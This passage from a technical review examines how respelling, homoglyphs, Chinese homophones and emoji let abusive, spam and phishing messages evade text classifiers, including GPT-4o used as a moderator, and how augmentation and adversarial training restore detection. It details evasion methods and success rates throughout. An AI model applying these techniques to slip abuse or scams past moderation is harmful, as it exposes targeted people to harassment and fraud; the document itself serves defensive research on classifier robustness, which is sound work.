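The paper's title refers to an attack that removes all the spaces from a message and adds the word "love". It reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for all five word-level detectors, and to 0.52 and 0.55 for the character-level ones. It also worked on Perspective, which scored the edited versions of the nine phrases from 2017 between 15% and 37%, below the service's 40% limit for comments it labels unlikely to be toxic. The paper argues that readers can still work out such a message, but does not test this on people.

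None of the two-class detectors worked well on unedited text from a different collection than the one they were trained on. One network had an average F1 across the hateful and ordinary classes of 0.83 on tweets like those it was trained on, but 0.14 on Wikipedia comments. This is partly because one collection defines abuse as racism and sexism and another defines it as personal attacks. A platform that uses a ready-made detector may therefore have a much lower detection rate than the published one before any text is edited.

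### Combining misspellings with synonyms

Those edits were the same for every detector, but ToxicTrap, an attack from Amazon Web Services, chooses its edits by querying the detector. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) ranked the words with the replace-one score described earlier and changed them in order of importance. For each word, the attack can insert, delete or swap characters, substitute a homoglyph, or replace the word with one of 20 others that have similar learned vectors. The recommended settings limit it to changing 10% of the words, require the edited text to stay close to the original in meaning, and allow only replacements of the same part of speech.

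The researchers attacked three detectors based on BERT and DistilBERT. Two were trained on about 1.5 million comments collected for a Jigsaw competition. One of these assigns a single label, while the other assigns separate labels such as insult and threat, and the attack had to remove all of them. The third classifies tweets as hateful, offensive or harmless.

| Detector | Synonyms only | Synonyms and character edits | Queries, combined attack | Words changed, combined attack |
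|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, single verdict | 96.8% | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% |
| Comments, several labels | 95.9% | 98.8% | 49 | 7.0% |
| Tweets, three classes | 66.7% | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |

The first two columns of figures are attack success rates. Combining synonym swaps with character edits worked best, and Bespalov and colleagues recommend it for most purposes. On the comments with a single verdict, adding character edits cut the attack's failure rate from 3.3% to 0.7%. But synonym swaps alone nearly always succeeded there, so these results can't show how much damage character edits would do by themselves.

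The tweet detector looks more robust, but a broader search, beam search, raised the attack's success rate to 90%, using 442 queries per tweet instead of 48. The tweets also came from a search for hateful phrases, and only about one in six was harmless. A detector trained on them may label a tweet offensive by default unless the text contains good evidence that it is harmless, in which case hiding one word would often not be enough to change the label.

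Some of the synonyms that fooled the detector also removed the abuse. In one test, a language model that suggests replacement words turned a "shitty arena tour" into a "wild arena tour", which is closer to praise. Another replacement turned "traitors" into "members". A detector that labels such a text harmless may be right. Character edits give a fairer test on this point, because a homoglyph in "traitors" leaves the insult fully readable.

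### Spellings that people really use

Attack algorithms invent most of their misspellings, whereas people who post abuse often copy spellings they have seen. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted over 600,000 such spellings of ordinary and offensive words from more than 18 million texts. These were mainly online comments, tweets and search queries, from sources chosen because they were likely to contain offensive language.

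Le and colleagues' method, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike. It extends Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Unlike Soundex, ANTHRO treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble, such as "0" as "o", and it can keep more letters at the start of the word, which separates words that only have similar consonants. To find variants of a word, ANTHRO looks up everything with the same sound code and discards any spelling beyond a chosen edit distance. With a limit of 2, a search for "dirty" returns "dirrrty".

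In the collected spellings, people repeat letters, hyphenate words ("de-pres-sion"), replace letters with others that sound the same, and use capitals to add a second meaning ("democRATs"). Attack algorithms more often produce typos such as "gabrage" for "garbage" or "dub" for "dumb", which are harder to understand or look like other words.

To measure the difference, the researchers generated misspellings of offensive words with several attacks and looked for them in real comments. They counted a spelling as present on Reddit if at least 50 people had used it. They then ran each attack with query access to BERT and RoBERTa detectors trained on toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The success rates below are averages over the three tasks. VIPER is an attack by Eger and colleagues that replaces letters with accented or similar-looking characters.

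| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments | Success against BERT | Success against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% | 75% | 85% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% | 83% | 79% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% | 58% | 44% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.1% | 7% | 100% |

ANTHRO's figures in the first two columns are high partly because its sources included comments from Reddit and news sites. The low figures for the other attacks are more informative. Half of TextBugger's misspellings of the most common offensive words were in use on Reddit, but people apparently rarely or never write most of what DeepWordBug and VIPER produce. A detector's score against DeepWordBug or VIPER may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles real comments.

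Realistic spellings were nonetheless about as damaging as artificial ones. VIPER's results are extreme because this version of BERT removes accents before processing the text, while RoBERTa does not. This BERT also converts capitals to lower case, so "democRATs" works only against RoBERTa. When the attack could use either real spellings or TextBugger's, it succeeded in 89% of cases against BERT and 92% against RoBERTa. People who compared edited comments also judged ANTHRO's versions closer to the original meaning than TextBugger's and more likely to have been written by a human.

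These success rates are for an attacker who tests many variants and keeps the best one. Random edits did much less damage to Perspective. When Le and colleagues inserted real spellings at random into 200 toxic comments, its score fell from 95% to 90% with a quarter of each comment changed and to 82% with half changed. The combined attack, which chose the words and spellings, lowered the score to 12%. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but it is presumably the detection rate, since every comment in the test was toxic and precision would have been 100% throughout.

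Ye and colleagues used ANTHRO to build a fixed test set with spellings that aren't adapted to the detector. They took public comments that raters had labelled toxic, found the word in each that most affected a BERT detector's score, and replaced it with a real variant. They paid crowd workers to check the results, because grouping words by sound also produces false matches, such as "mam" for "maim". Five workers saw each sentence next to its original. Removing tasks in which workers couldn't find the changed word left 1,707 sentences, of which the researchers kept the 1,339 that workers judged plausible.

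At a threshold of 50%, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the respelled ones. A RoBERTa detector caught 91.5% of the originals but at most 55.7% of the respelled ones. Respelling one word per comment was enough to evade RoBERTa on at least a third of the comments it had caught. This is probably the best available estimate of what ordinary commenters achieve without testing their messages, although the researchers used a detector to choose the word. The set also includes changes of case, such as "sTuPId", which have no effect on a detector that converts everything to lower case.

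### Chinese homophones and emoji

In Chinese, people often disguise a word by replacing its characters with others that sound the same or similar. A character usually stands for one syllable, and many characters share each syllable. "太贱" (tài jiàn, roughly "so vile") can become "肽键" (tàijiàn), the chemical term "peptide bond". Each substitution has an edit distance of 1, as "fr3e" does, but the detector receives familiar characters with an unrelated meaning rather than an unknown word, and nothing in their form reveals the change.

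In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on 4,582 sentences from Chinese social media, half of them offensive. In one version of each sentence, they replaced 30% of the characters with homophones. In another, they replaced words with emoji at the same rate, using an emoji for a similar-sounding word where no direct match existed. They tested a BERT-based detector, three open language models trained for the task, and OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless sentences when the language models were instructed in Chinese.

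| Detector | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| COLDetector (BERT) | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so most of these detectors were weak to begin with. The losses are smaller than those in the English tests, but the two can't be compared directly because half the sentences were harmless and the program replaced any word in its dictionary, whether or not it was the insult. In one published example, the emoji left the most offensive words untouched. Someone trying to evade a filter would disguise those words first, so the test probably understates the risk.

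With English instructions, GPT-4o's score on the emoji sentences fell from 0.764 to 0.621, a much larger loss than with Chinese instructions.

GPT-4o correctly labelled several disguised sentences offensive but misinterpreted them, whereas two Chinese students who use social media could reconstruct the originals. Another message consisted of a few emoji and the English word "house", which sounds a little like the Chinese for "a good death". GPT-4o found nothing harmful in it, but the students understood it as saying that men who fawn on women don't deserve to die well.

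Since the characters keep their sound, Xiao and colleagues tried adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, to each message. This raised GPT-4o's score on homophones slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741, but lowered the scores of the three open models. The models apparently could not connect the sounds with the words they stood for. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current language models may do considerably better. The test also left out other common disguises, such as splitting a character into its parts.

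### How abuse differs from spam

Abusive messages tend to be short. The tweets in these collections are about a tenth as long as an average Enron email, and the abuse may depend on a single word. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word into "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 3% to 82%. A word that changes the score this much is an obvious target for respelling. After one edit, a filter usually has less evidence left in an abusive message than in an advertisement.

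Abusers also have different aims from spammers. A spammer can write to thousands of people and still profit if most of them ignore a message that looks odd. Someone harassing a particular person needs that person, or an audience, to understand the insult, but doesn't need them to trust the message or follow a link. A strange spelling is therefore less of a problem for the abuser, provided the word remains recognisable. People who often face an insult probably recognise disguised forms of it that an outsider would miss. Respelling can also get past the filters that some platforms give users to mute messages containing chosen words.

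Popular altered spellings spread through a community, so an abuser can find one that evades the detector without querying it. This should also help the defender, because a filter can learn those spellings, but people can easily make more by repeating letters or inventing puns.

Many unusual spellings are not meant to evade filters. Ye and colleagues gave their crowd workers three motives for such spellings: avoiding filters, attracting attention ("brooooooo") and making a joke or political point ("repubLIEcan"). People also replace letters with asterisks to soften a swear word or to quote an insult without repeating it. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a searchable database of respelled words, therefore counts any altered spelling as a "perturbation", whether or not it fools a detector.

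Some people try to evade filters without abusing anyone. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes political activists in China who use homophones of banned words to get past keyword filters on the social network Weibo. The disguised insults in the Chinese test use the same technique, so a detector that treats every such substitution as a sign of abuse would flag the activists' messages too.

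## How training data are augmented with edited messages

Lowd and Meek restored their filters by retraining them on spam that contained the attackers' added words. Developers now use the same remedy against respelling. They respell some of their labeled messages and train the filter on the result. They don't have to label the new copies, because they assume that respelled spam is still spam.

### The procedure

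A basic version has six steps:

1. Split the labelled messages into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set.
2. Choose which training messages to edit, for example a tenth of the spam.
3. Choose the types of edit and their rate, such as one look-alike character in each spam keyword.
4. Make one or more edited copies of each chosen message, and give each copy the label of its original.
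5. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.
6. Set the threshold on the validation messages, then measure detection and false positives on both unaltered and edited test messages.

If the training set contains "Claim free prize now", an edited copy might be "Claim fr3e prize now", also labelled spam. A word-counting filter then gains an entry for "fr3e". A subword model can learn that the pieces "fr", "3" and "e" in sequence indicate spam, which may also help it detect spam with similar spellings.

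The data have to be split into training and test sets before any messages are edited, because otherwise the filter may train on copies of messages that later appear in its test. Salman and colleagues are inconsistent about which set their edited messages came from. They name the test set in one passage and the training set in another. In a later passage, on a follow-up experiment, they state that all the edited training examples came from the training set, so the mention of the test set is probably a mistake.

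If a filter uses a fixed word list, the developer also needs to add the edited copies before compiling the list. Otherwise the filter treats every respelled word as "unknown" during training and can learn only how suspicious unknown words are in general.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of classifiers on Portuguese and English text, found that typing errors were enough to make a confidence threshold chosen on clean text unreliable. It recommends choosing the threshold on messages that resemble real traffic, including its errors.

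### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training adjusts a classifier's weights, θ, to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how wrong its output is. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With N messages and m random copies of each, the objective is to

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + (1/m) Σⱼ L(x′ᵢⱼ, yᵢ; θ) ]

where yᵢ is the label of message xᵢ and x′ᵢⱼ is its j-th copy. Every copy of a message counts equally, however easy it is to classify.

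Adversarial training uses only the most damaging version of each message:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max L(x′, yᵢ; θ), with the maximum taken over all x′ in S(xᵢ)

Here S(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, such as all strings within a given edit distance of it. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) uses this objective and, for character edits, defines S(x) as all single-character variants of a sentence.

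The four-word filter from the earlier example shows the difference. Its losses on four copies of the same spam message are:

| Copy | Spam probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim free prize n0w | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Cla1m free prize now | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Claim free pr1ze now | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Claim fr3e prize now | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Random augmentation reduces the average loss over the edited copies, here 0.35, so a quarter of the copies it trains on contain "n0w", which the filter already handles well. Adversarial training uses only the copy with the highest loss, which contains "fr3e". Once the filter has learned that spelling, a different copy has the highest loss, and the search must be repeated with the new weights.

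Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it repeats this search. Random edits need no calls to the classifier, so the only extra computation comes from training on a larger set. To find the worst copy with certainty, the developer would have to classify every candidate, up to 22,791 of them for a single edit to the 160-character message used earlier to compare attacks. DeepWordBug's replace-one search needs only 31 queries for that message, but with 10,000 such messages and ten epochs (passes through the training data), it still adds 3.1 million classifications to the 100,000 that ordinary training requires.

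Cohen and colleagues use a cheaper approximation. They calculate the gradient g of the loss once, on the unaltered text, and choose the variant z that maximises

g · (E(z) − E(x))

where E turns a text into vectors. This takes one additional forward and backward pass for each batch of messages. On a task that classifies the relation between two words, it raised accuracy with swapped letters from 57% to 63%. As with HotFlip, the formula is reliable only for small changes, and Cohen and colleagues themselves observe that an edit which breaks up a token moves its vectors a long way. The variant it selects is probably a difficult one, but not necessarily the worst. For larger rewrites, they drop the gradient and calculate the loss for each of k prepared versions, which takes k forward passes.

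### Choosing the messages and the edits

Salman and colleagues edited only spam, and Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, edited only phishing emails when they trained three small character-level networks. This is realistic because legitimate senders have no reason to disguise their words, but the filter is then trained on artificial misspellings in only one class and could flag accidental typos. Sajad U P (2025), in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, drew the emails for editing from both classes.

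The share of training messages that are edited varies widely. Salman and colleagues edited 10% of their training spam, or about 2,100 messages, which would make about 19,000 copies if each message received all nine types of edit. Chiper and Ionescu copied 40% of their phishing emails, which comes to roughly 30,000 copies in a training set of about 163,000 emails. Both teams added the copies to the originals. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* instead describes applying a random edit to half of the training texts, which keeps the training set the same size, so training takes no longer. The classifier lost no accuracy on clean text.

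A developer can edit only listed keywords or make random edits throughout the text. Editing keywords, as Salman and colleagues did, concentrates the training on words that spammers are likely to disguise, but a new campaign may use words that aren't on the list. Random edits don't depend on a list and look more like ordinary typing errors, but most of them fall on unimportant words, and some damage links.

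The edited copies can stay fixed or change each epoch. Suppose 100 spam messages contain "free", and each gets a copy with one random edit in that word. If all 229 possible misspellings are equally likely, the fixed copies will contain about 35% of them on average. Making new copies in each of ten epochs raises this to 99%. The difference should matter most for filters that treat each spelling as a separate word.

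*GCC-Spam* (Wang, Xu and Pan, 2025), a study of Chinese spam, compared these options using messages written by a large language model. The model imitated existing spam and legitimate messages, and its instructions encouraged it to substitute characters that look or sound similar. The filter was 88.9% accurate when all the new messages were generated before training, and 97.2% accurate when the model instead imitated the filter's latest mistakes after every epoch. This is weak evidence for renewing the copies, because the first figure comes from a test on 52,935 messages, which may have included generated ones, and the second from a test on 16,007. The second method also chose its examples differently, so its advantage may come from targeting mistakes.

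A further option is a consistency loss, which penalises the classifier for giving different outputs for a message and its edited copy:

L(x, y; θ) + L(x′, y; θ) + λ D(f(x), f(x′))

The function f gives the classifier's output, D measures the difference between two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If D is the squared difference in spam probability, scores of 0.90 for "free" and 0.55 for "fr3e" give a penalty of about 0.12λ. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, so a developer could also apply it to unlabelled messages. It would be useless on its own, because a classifier that gives every message the same score incurs no penalty.

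*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tests a related idea on a BERT model that turns sentences into vectors. Half of the training pairs that should have similar vectors consisted of a clean text and a copy with character noise. This improved robustness to character noise only, whereas a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise also preserved robustness to changed words. Wang and colleagues add a loss that makes the vectors of all messages in the same class more similar. This is broader than a consistency loss, which pairs each message with its own copy.

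The published settings differ in nearly every respect:

| Recipe | Messages edited | Changes | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 10% of spam | at most one character per keyword, plus invisible edits and word substitutions | added to the originals |
| Chiper and Ionescu | 40% of phishing emails | 20% of characters | added to the originals |
| Sajad U P | 30% of all emails | about 10% of characters, plus small shifts in the word vectors | in place of the originals |
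| *Confidence Is Not a Promise* | half of all texts | random noise | in place of the originals |
| Cohen and colleagues | part of every batch | one character, chosen with the gradient | in place of the originals |
| Wang and colleagues, augmentation tests | imitations of both classes | similar characters and new wording | added once or after every epoch |

### What an edit rate does to words

Many recipes state their edit rate as a share of characters, which makes the changes sound smaller than they are. If each character has a probability p of being altered, independently of the others, a word of L letters stays intact with probability (1 − p)^L. The probability that it changes is therefore

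1 − (1 − p)^L

| Edit rate p | Four-letter word | Six-letter word | Twelve-letter word | Six-letter word, two or more edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 26% | 46% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 47% | 72% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 74% | 93% | 34% |

*Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of mental health prediction from text, sets the noise in its tests this way, with p between 0.05 and 0.25. At p = 0.25, 82% of six-letter words change.

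At a rate of 0.10, the share of altered six-letter words is close to the 40% in Rayner and colleagues' reading test with swapped letters. But random noise also deletes letters and inserts wrong ones, which probably makes the text harder to read than swaps do. At 0.20, a third of six-letter words have at least two edits. Text with look-alike characters stays readable at much higher rates, and invisible characters don't affect reading at all, so a developer who mixes several types of edit should set a separate rate for each.

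An edited copy's label is valid only if a reader would still classify the message the same way. Heavy editing can make an advertisement unreadable, and if the developer edits only spam, such copies train the filter to classify gibberish as spam. Even a single edit can make a label wrong. Deleting the "m" in "dumb" gives "dub", which may remove the insult from a comment still labeled "abusive". Developers can check the labels by asking people to classify a sample of the copies without seeing the originals, and can reduce the edit rate if the answers differ from the labels.

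Training on copies that are more heavily edited than the messages a classifier is expected to face can still help. Chiper and Ionescu altered 20% of the characters in training and 10% in testing, and their best network's accuracy on edited emails rose from 96.0% to 98.6%.

### A recipe that also shifts the word vectors

The phishing detector that Sajad U P published in November 2025 combines character noise with a form of adversarial training. It uses DistilBERT and a public collection of about 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing. In 30% of the training emails, a program inserts, deletes or substitutes about 10% of the characters, with substitutions weighted toward look-alikes such as "0" for "o".

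The second part, the fast gradient method, takes place after the tokeniser has split the text and the model has converted the tokens into vectors, e. It moves these vectors slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

δ = ε g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to e, ‖g‖ is its length, and ε = 0.01 is the size of the shift. The model then trains on

L(e) + λL(e + δ), with λ = 0.5.

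The shifted version counts only half as much as the unshifted one, although the paper describes the weighting as equal. The shifted vectors generally don't correspond to any real text, but the method can calculate them directly, without trying thousands of spellings.

Sajad U P trained four versions of the detector and tested them on the same emails with increasing amounts of character noise. The table gives each version's accuracy.

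| Training | No noise | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Shifted vectors | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Character noise | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Both | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Character noise accounts for nearly all the improvement. At the 20% rate, it raised accuracy by 37 points, while shifted vectors alone raised it by six. Cohen and colleagues' observation about broken tokens may explain this gap, because a respelled word's vector is often much further from the original's than these small shifts reach. Adding the shifts to character noise raised accuracy by another 1.6 points, or about 45 of the roughly 2,800 test emails. All versions used the same random seed, so some of that gain could be due to chance.

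Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed phishing from wrongly flagged legitimate emails, and the table doesn't show how much phishing each version caught. Labelling every email legitimate would have given an accuracy of about 61%. The ordinary detector's accuracy was 54.5% under the heaviest noise, so it must have wrongly flagged at least a tenth of the legitimate emails.

The test noise used the same three kinds of edit as the training noise, at up to twice the rate. The results therefore show that the detector can handle more frequent edits of the kinds it trained on. They don't cover swapped letters, added spaces or invisible characters. The program also placed the edits at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones.

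### Software for making the copies

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, presented a free Python library that contains 16 published attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. It has three commands that produce edited training data:

- "augment" makes edited copies for use with any classifier. The user sets the share of each text to change and the number of copies.
- "train --augment" makes such copies once, adds them to the training set and then trains a model.
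- "train --attack" first trains on clean text for several epochs. It then replaces each message with an adversarial version and periodically repeats the attack on the updated model.

After 75 epochs of training against the DeepWordBug attack, a sentiment classifier's accuracy under that attack rose from 23% to 45%, but its accuracy on clean text fell from 77% to 73%.

Some of the library's attacks, such as its version of HotFlip, swap whole words instead of misspelling them. EDA, one of its standard augmentation recipes, also works on words, so a developer who wants protection against misspellings such as "fr3e" has to select character edits explicitly. Salman and colleagues extended the library to insert spaces and to enforce their keyword rules.

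For other kinds of edit, developers can turn to Zéroe, Boucher and colleagues' published code or ANTHRO's collection of real misspellings.

Wang and colleagues trained a generator alongside their Chinese spam filter. For each character in a spam message, the generator selects either no change or a replacement character. Its reward is 1 − D(x′), where D(x′) is the filter's spam probability for the edited message, so the reward is higher when the filter rates the message as less likely to be spam. A second term penalises replacements that neither look nor sound like the original character. Once trained, such a generator can produce an edited copy without searching through thousands of candidates, but its edits may become less effective at evading the filter if the filter continues to train and the generator does not.

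### Adversarial training without misspellings

Some detectors described as robust to adversarial attacks are trained only on changes to words and sentences. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) expanded 5,000 collected messages to 20,000, divided equally between ordinary scams, adversarial scams and harmless messages. They replaced words with synonyms, deleted each word with 10% probability, and shuffled sentences. They also had a language model rewrite scams in a neutral, professional tone without urgent requests. For example, a clumsy job offer became a polite description of the same part-time role, with the same salary and contact address.

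Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, was trained on these messages and tested on a separate collection of original and rewritten scams. It was 87% accurate, compared with 59% for the same model without this training but with a few examples in its prompt. In the full system, four simpler classifiers label each message first, and the language model is used only when they disagree. This raised accuracy to 90% and cut the average processing time from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds per message.

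Chang and colleagues define an adversarial scam by these changes in wording, none of which changes how a word is spelled. Their results are therefore evidence that the system is robust to reworded scams, but it was neither trained nor tested on respelled words such as "sa1ary".

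## What augmentation gains, and against which edits

Retraining a filter on edited messages usually improves its results on messages edited in the same way. Senders can respond by switching to another type of edit or by testing new spellings until one gets past the retrained filter. There is less published evidence on how well retrained filters handle these responses, and it is less encouraging.

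### The same edits in training and testing

Chiper and Ionescu attacked their three phishing detectors with the kinds of edit DeepWordBug uses. CharCNN detects short character patterns, CharGRU processes the email from start to end, and CharBiLSTM processes it in both directions. The attack altered 10% of the characters in the phishing emails only. The table gives each detector's accuracy before and after the researchers added edited phishing emails to its training set.

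| Network | Ordinary training, unaltered emails | Ordinary training, edited phishing | Retrained, edited phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharCNN | 93.7% | 91.3% | 95.2% |
| CharGRU | 97.7% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| CharBiLSTM | 96.6% | 96.0% | 98.1% |

CharGRU made about 810 errors on the 34,915 test emails before the attack, 1,390 under attack and 500 after retraining. Since the legitimate emails did not change, the 580 additional errors under attack must be missed phishing emails. If 47% of the test emails were phishing, as in the whole collection, the attack lowered CharGRU's detection rate by only about 3.5 percentage points.

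This is a small loss for an edit rate of 10%, and DeepWordBug has done far more damage elsewhere. One possible reason is that the attack may have placed many of its edits at random, since the attacker in the paper sees only the predicted class, not the scores that DeepWordBug uses to rank words.

All three retrained networks did better on the edited emails than the original networks had on unaltered ones. The roughly 30,000 additional training emails may have helped, but the networks may also have used the edits as a sign of phishing, since no legitimate email in the training or test data contained any. The paper doesn't report testing the retrained networks on unaltered emails, so the 98.6% doesn't show that CharGRU still catches phishing with correct spelling.

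The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a separate comparison with Llama 3.2, a small open language model, the retrained CharGRU was only 94.9% accurate on 1,000 adversarial emails, though accuracy on a random sample of that size should be within about a point of 98.6%. For CharCNN, the paper reports 93.7% accuracy on unaltered emails but 75.8% recall, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. By definition, recall averaged this way equals accuracy. Under attack, retraining raised CharCNN's accuracy by four points but this recall by twelve.

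Salman and colleagues found a much larger gain against homoglyphs, which had cut their BERT filter's detection rate from 99.0% to 41.3%. After they retrained it on copies with every type of edit in their study, it caught 99.5% of the homoglyph spam. The homoglyphs in training and testing came from the same published code, so both probably used the same replacement characters. Unicode contains many other look-alikes, and a filter that has learned one set could do worse on another.

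For the visible character edits, retraining raised detection from 94–97% to at least 98.7%. Detection of unaltered spam in the same sample fell from 99.0% to 97.9%, so the retrained filter caught a larger share of the misspelled spam than of the correctly spelled spam. Like CharGRU, it may have learned to treat the edits as evidence. The loss on unaltered spam was smaller in the full test set, where the retrained filter missed 14 more of the 5,000 spam messages.

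### Edits left out of training

To see what happens when senders change their methods, Salman and colleagues trained another version of BERT with only two types of edited copy, inserted letters and invisible characters, keeping the other training settings unchanged. They then tested this version on seven types of edit held out of its training. The table compares its detection rates with those of ordinary BERT and of the version trained on every edit.

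| Edit in the test messages | Ordinary BERT | Trained on every edit | Trained on two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Inserted letter (in both trainings) | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Invisible character (in both trainings) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Added space | 94.1% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Deleted letter | 95.2% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Look-alike | 96.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Swap | 95.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
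| Whole word replaced | 97.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Homoglyph | 41.3% | 99.5% | 79.7% |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 98.2% | 94.2% |

The paper uses the gap between the last two columns to measure how well the protection generalises. On the five visible held-out edits, the gap is at most 2.3 points. It is 4.0 points for reordered text, which failed the delivery test on real phones, and 19.8 points for homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues conclude that training on some edits protects almost completely against similar ones, but much less against edits that change how characters are encoded.

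The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weaker than the small gaps suggest. Ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of the spam altered by these five edits, leaving little to gain. Added spaces left the most room for improvement, and on them training on two edits gained half as much as full training. One of the five edits also replaces whole words, so its result is not evidence about misspellings.

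Most of these gaps are also within the margin of error. With 300 test messages, the 95% margin is about 4.5 points for a detection rate near 80% and about one point for a rate near 99%. A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points is about one message, and two training runs can differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to the held-out edits. For example, the version trained on two edits did 4.1 points better on invisible characters than the version trained on every edit, although both had trained on invisible characters. The 2.3-point gap for added spaces therefore means little, but the 19.8-point gap for homoglyphs is far too large to be due to chance.

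The way BERT splits words may explain the pattern. With the small invented vocabulary used earlier, "frxee" becomes "fr", "x" and "ee". An added space ("fr ee") and a deletion ("fre") produce some of the same pieces, so a filter that learned to associate those pieces with spam can use them for these edits too. But a homoglyph can turn the whole word into "unknown", or into pieces that did not occur in the edited training copies.

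Because BERT's tokeniser discards most invisible characters, training on them probably did little to prepare it for homoglyphs. The experiment therefore does not show whether training on one encoding-level edit helps against another. RoBERTa, which keeps invisible characters, would be a better model for testing this.

Training on edited text that contained no homoglyphs still nearly doubled the detection of homoglyph spam, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from training on every edit. BERT may have learned from the inserted letters that unusual fragments suggest spam. But a sender who switched to homoglyphs would still get one message in five past this filter, compared with one in 200 after training on every edit. Developers can easily add homoglyphs to the training data once they know about them, but the experiment suggests how much detection a filter might lose when senders use an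 edit missing from its training data.

Word-counting filters may gain much less from this kind of transfer because they treat each spelling as a separate word. Salman and colleagues retrained only BERT, although visible edits had degraded their word-counting filters far more, and retraining those would have been a harder test.

As noted earlier, the paper is inconsistent about where the edited training messages came from. If BERT trained on versions of the test messages, it could have recognised them by their unedited words without learning to handle the edits.

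Such a leak could have only a limited effect, however. Copies of a tenth of the test spam would cover about a tenth of the messages used to measure robustness. Even if the filter caught all of these, its detection rate would rise by only a tenth of the share it had previously missed. That is about six points for homoglyphs and less than one point for each visible edit, so a leak could not explain the rise from 41.3% to 99.5%.

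A similar problem can arise even if all the copies came from the training set. Bulk senders reuse templates, so a random split can put nearly identical messages in both the training and test sets. Splitting the messages by campaign or by date would give a more realistic test.

Before researchers tested retrained spam filters in this way, Belinkov and Bisk compared types of noise in machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2018), they altered every word in a sentence with either artificial or natural errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that Belinkov and Bisk found character-level translation systems overly sensitive even to random changes such as keyboard typos. The distinction between artificial and natural errors matters for filters too, so a detector trained on generated misspellings should also be tested on ones that people use, such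 as those in ANTHRO's collection.

Training a classifier on text with replaced words seems to give no protection against character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on short film-review texts to resist TextGrad, an attack that replaces words. They then used Charmer to search for a single character edit that would change the model's classification. Charmer succeeded on 64.0% of the texts when the model had ordinary training and on 67.3% when it had been trained against TextGrad. The paper presents this as evidence that an existing defence makes models more vulnerable to character edits.

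The data are too noisy to support that claim. The 67.3% is an average over five training runs with a reported spread of ±4.87 points, which is larger than the rise. If this spread is a standard deviation, the 95% range for the average is about 61% to 73%, so the true effect could be a small improvement. Training on character edits did not help against word replacement either. The success rate of TextFooler, another attack that replaces words, stayed at 95.2%. A scam detector trained only on reworded messages may therefore be just as vulnerable to misspellings as before.

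### Stored messages and fresh attacks

Researchers can test a retrained filter on edited messages they stored before retraining, as Salman and colleagues did, or they can run the attack again on the new filter. Chiper and Ionescu don't say which method they used.

Testing a retrained filter only on stored edited messages can overstate what augmentation gains, as the four-word filter shows. It misses "Claim fr3e pr1ze now", which scores −1.3. Suppose the developer adds this message to the training set, and the filter learns to give "fr3e" and "pr1ze" the same weights as the correct spellings. The message now scores 2.2, and the filter catches it. But an attacker can then send "Claim fere prlze now", which the filter misses because it scores −1.3, the same as the first message did before retraining.

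Suppose instead that the filter learns to give every unknown word a weight of 0.8. It then catches both messages with a score of 0.3, and misspelling "claim" as well only lowers the score to 0.1. A fresh attack that can only turn single words into unknown ones will fail. If the attacker can also delete spaces, one edit is enough. In "Claim freeprize now", the two strongest words become a single unknown word, and the score is

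1.0 + 0.8 + 0.1 − 2.4 = −0.5.

A result from a fresh attack therefore applies only to the types of edit that the attack could make.

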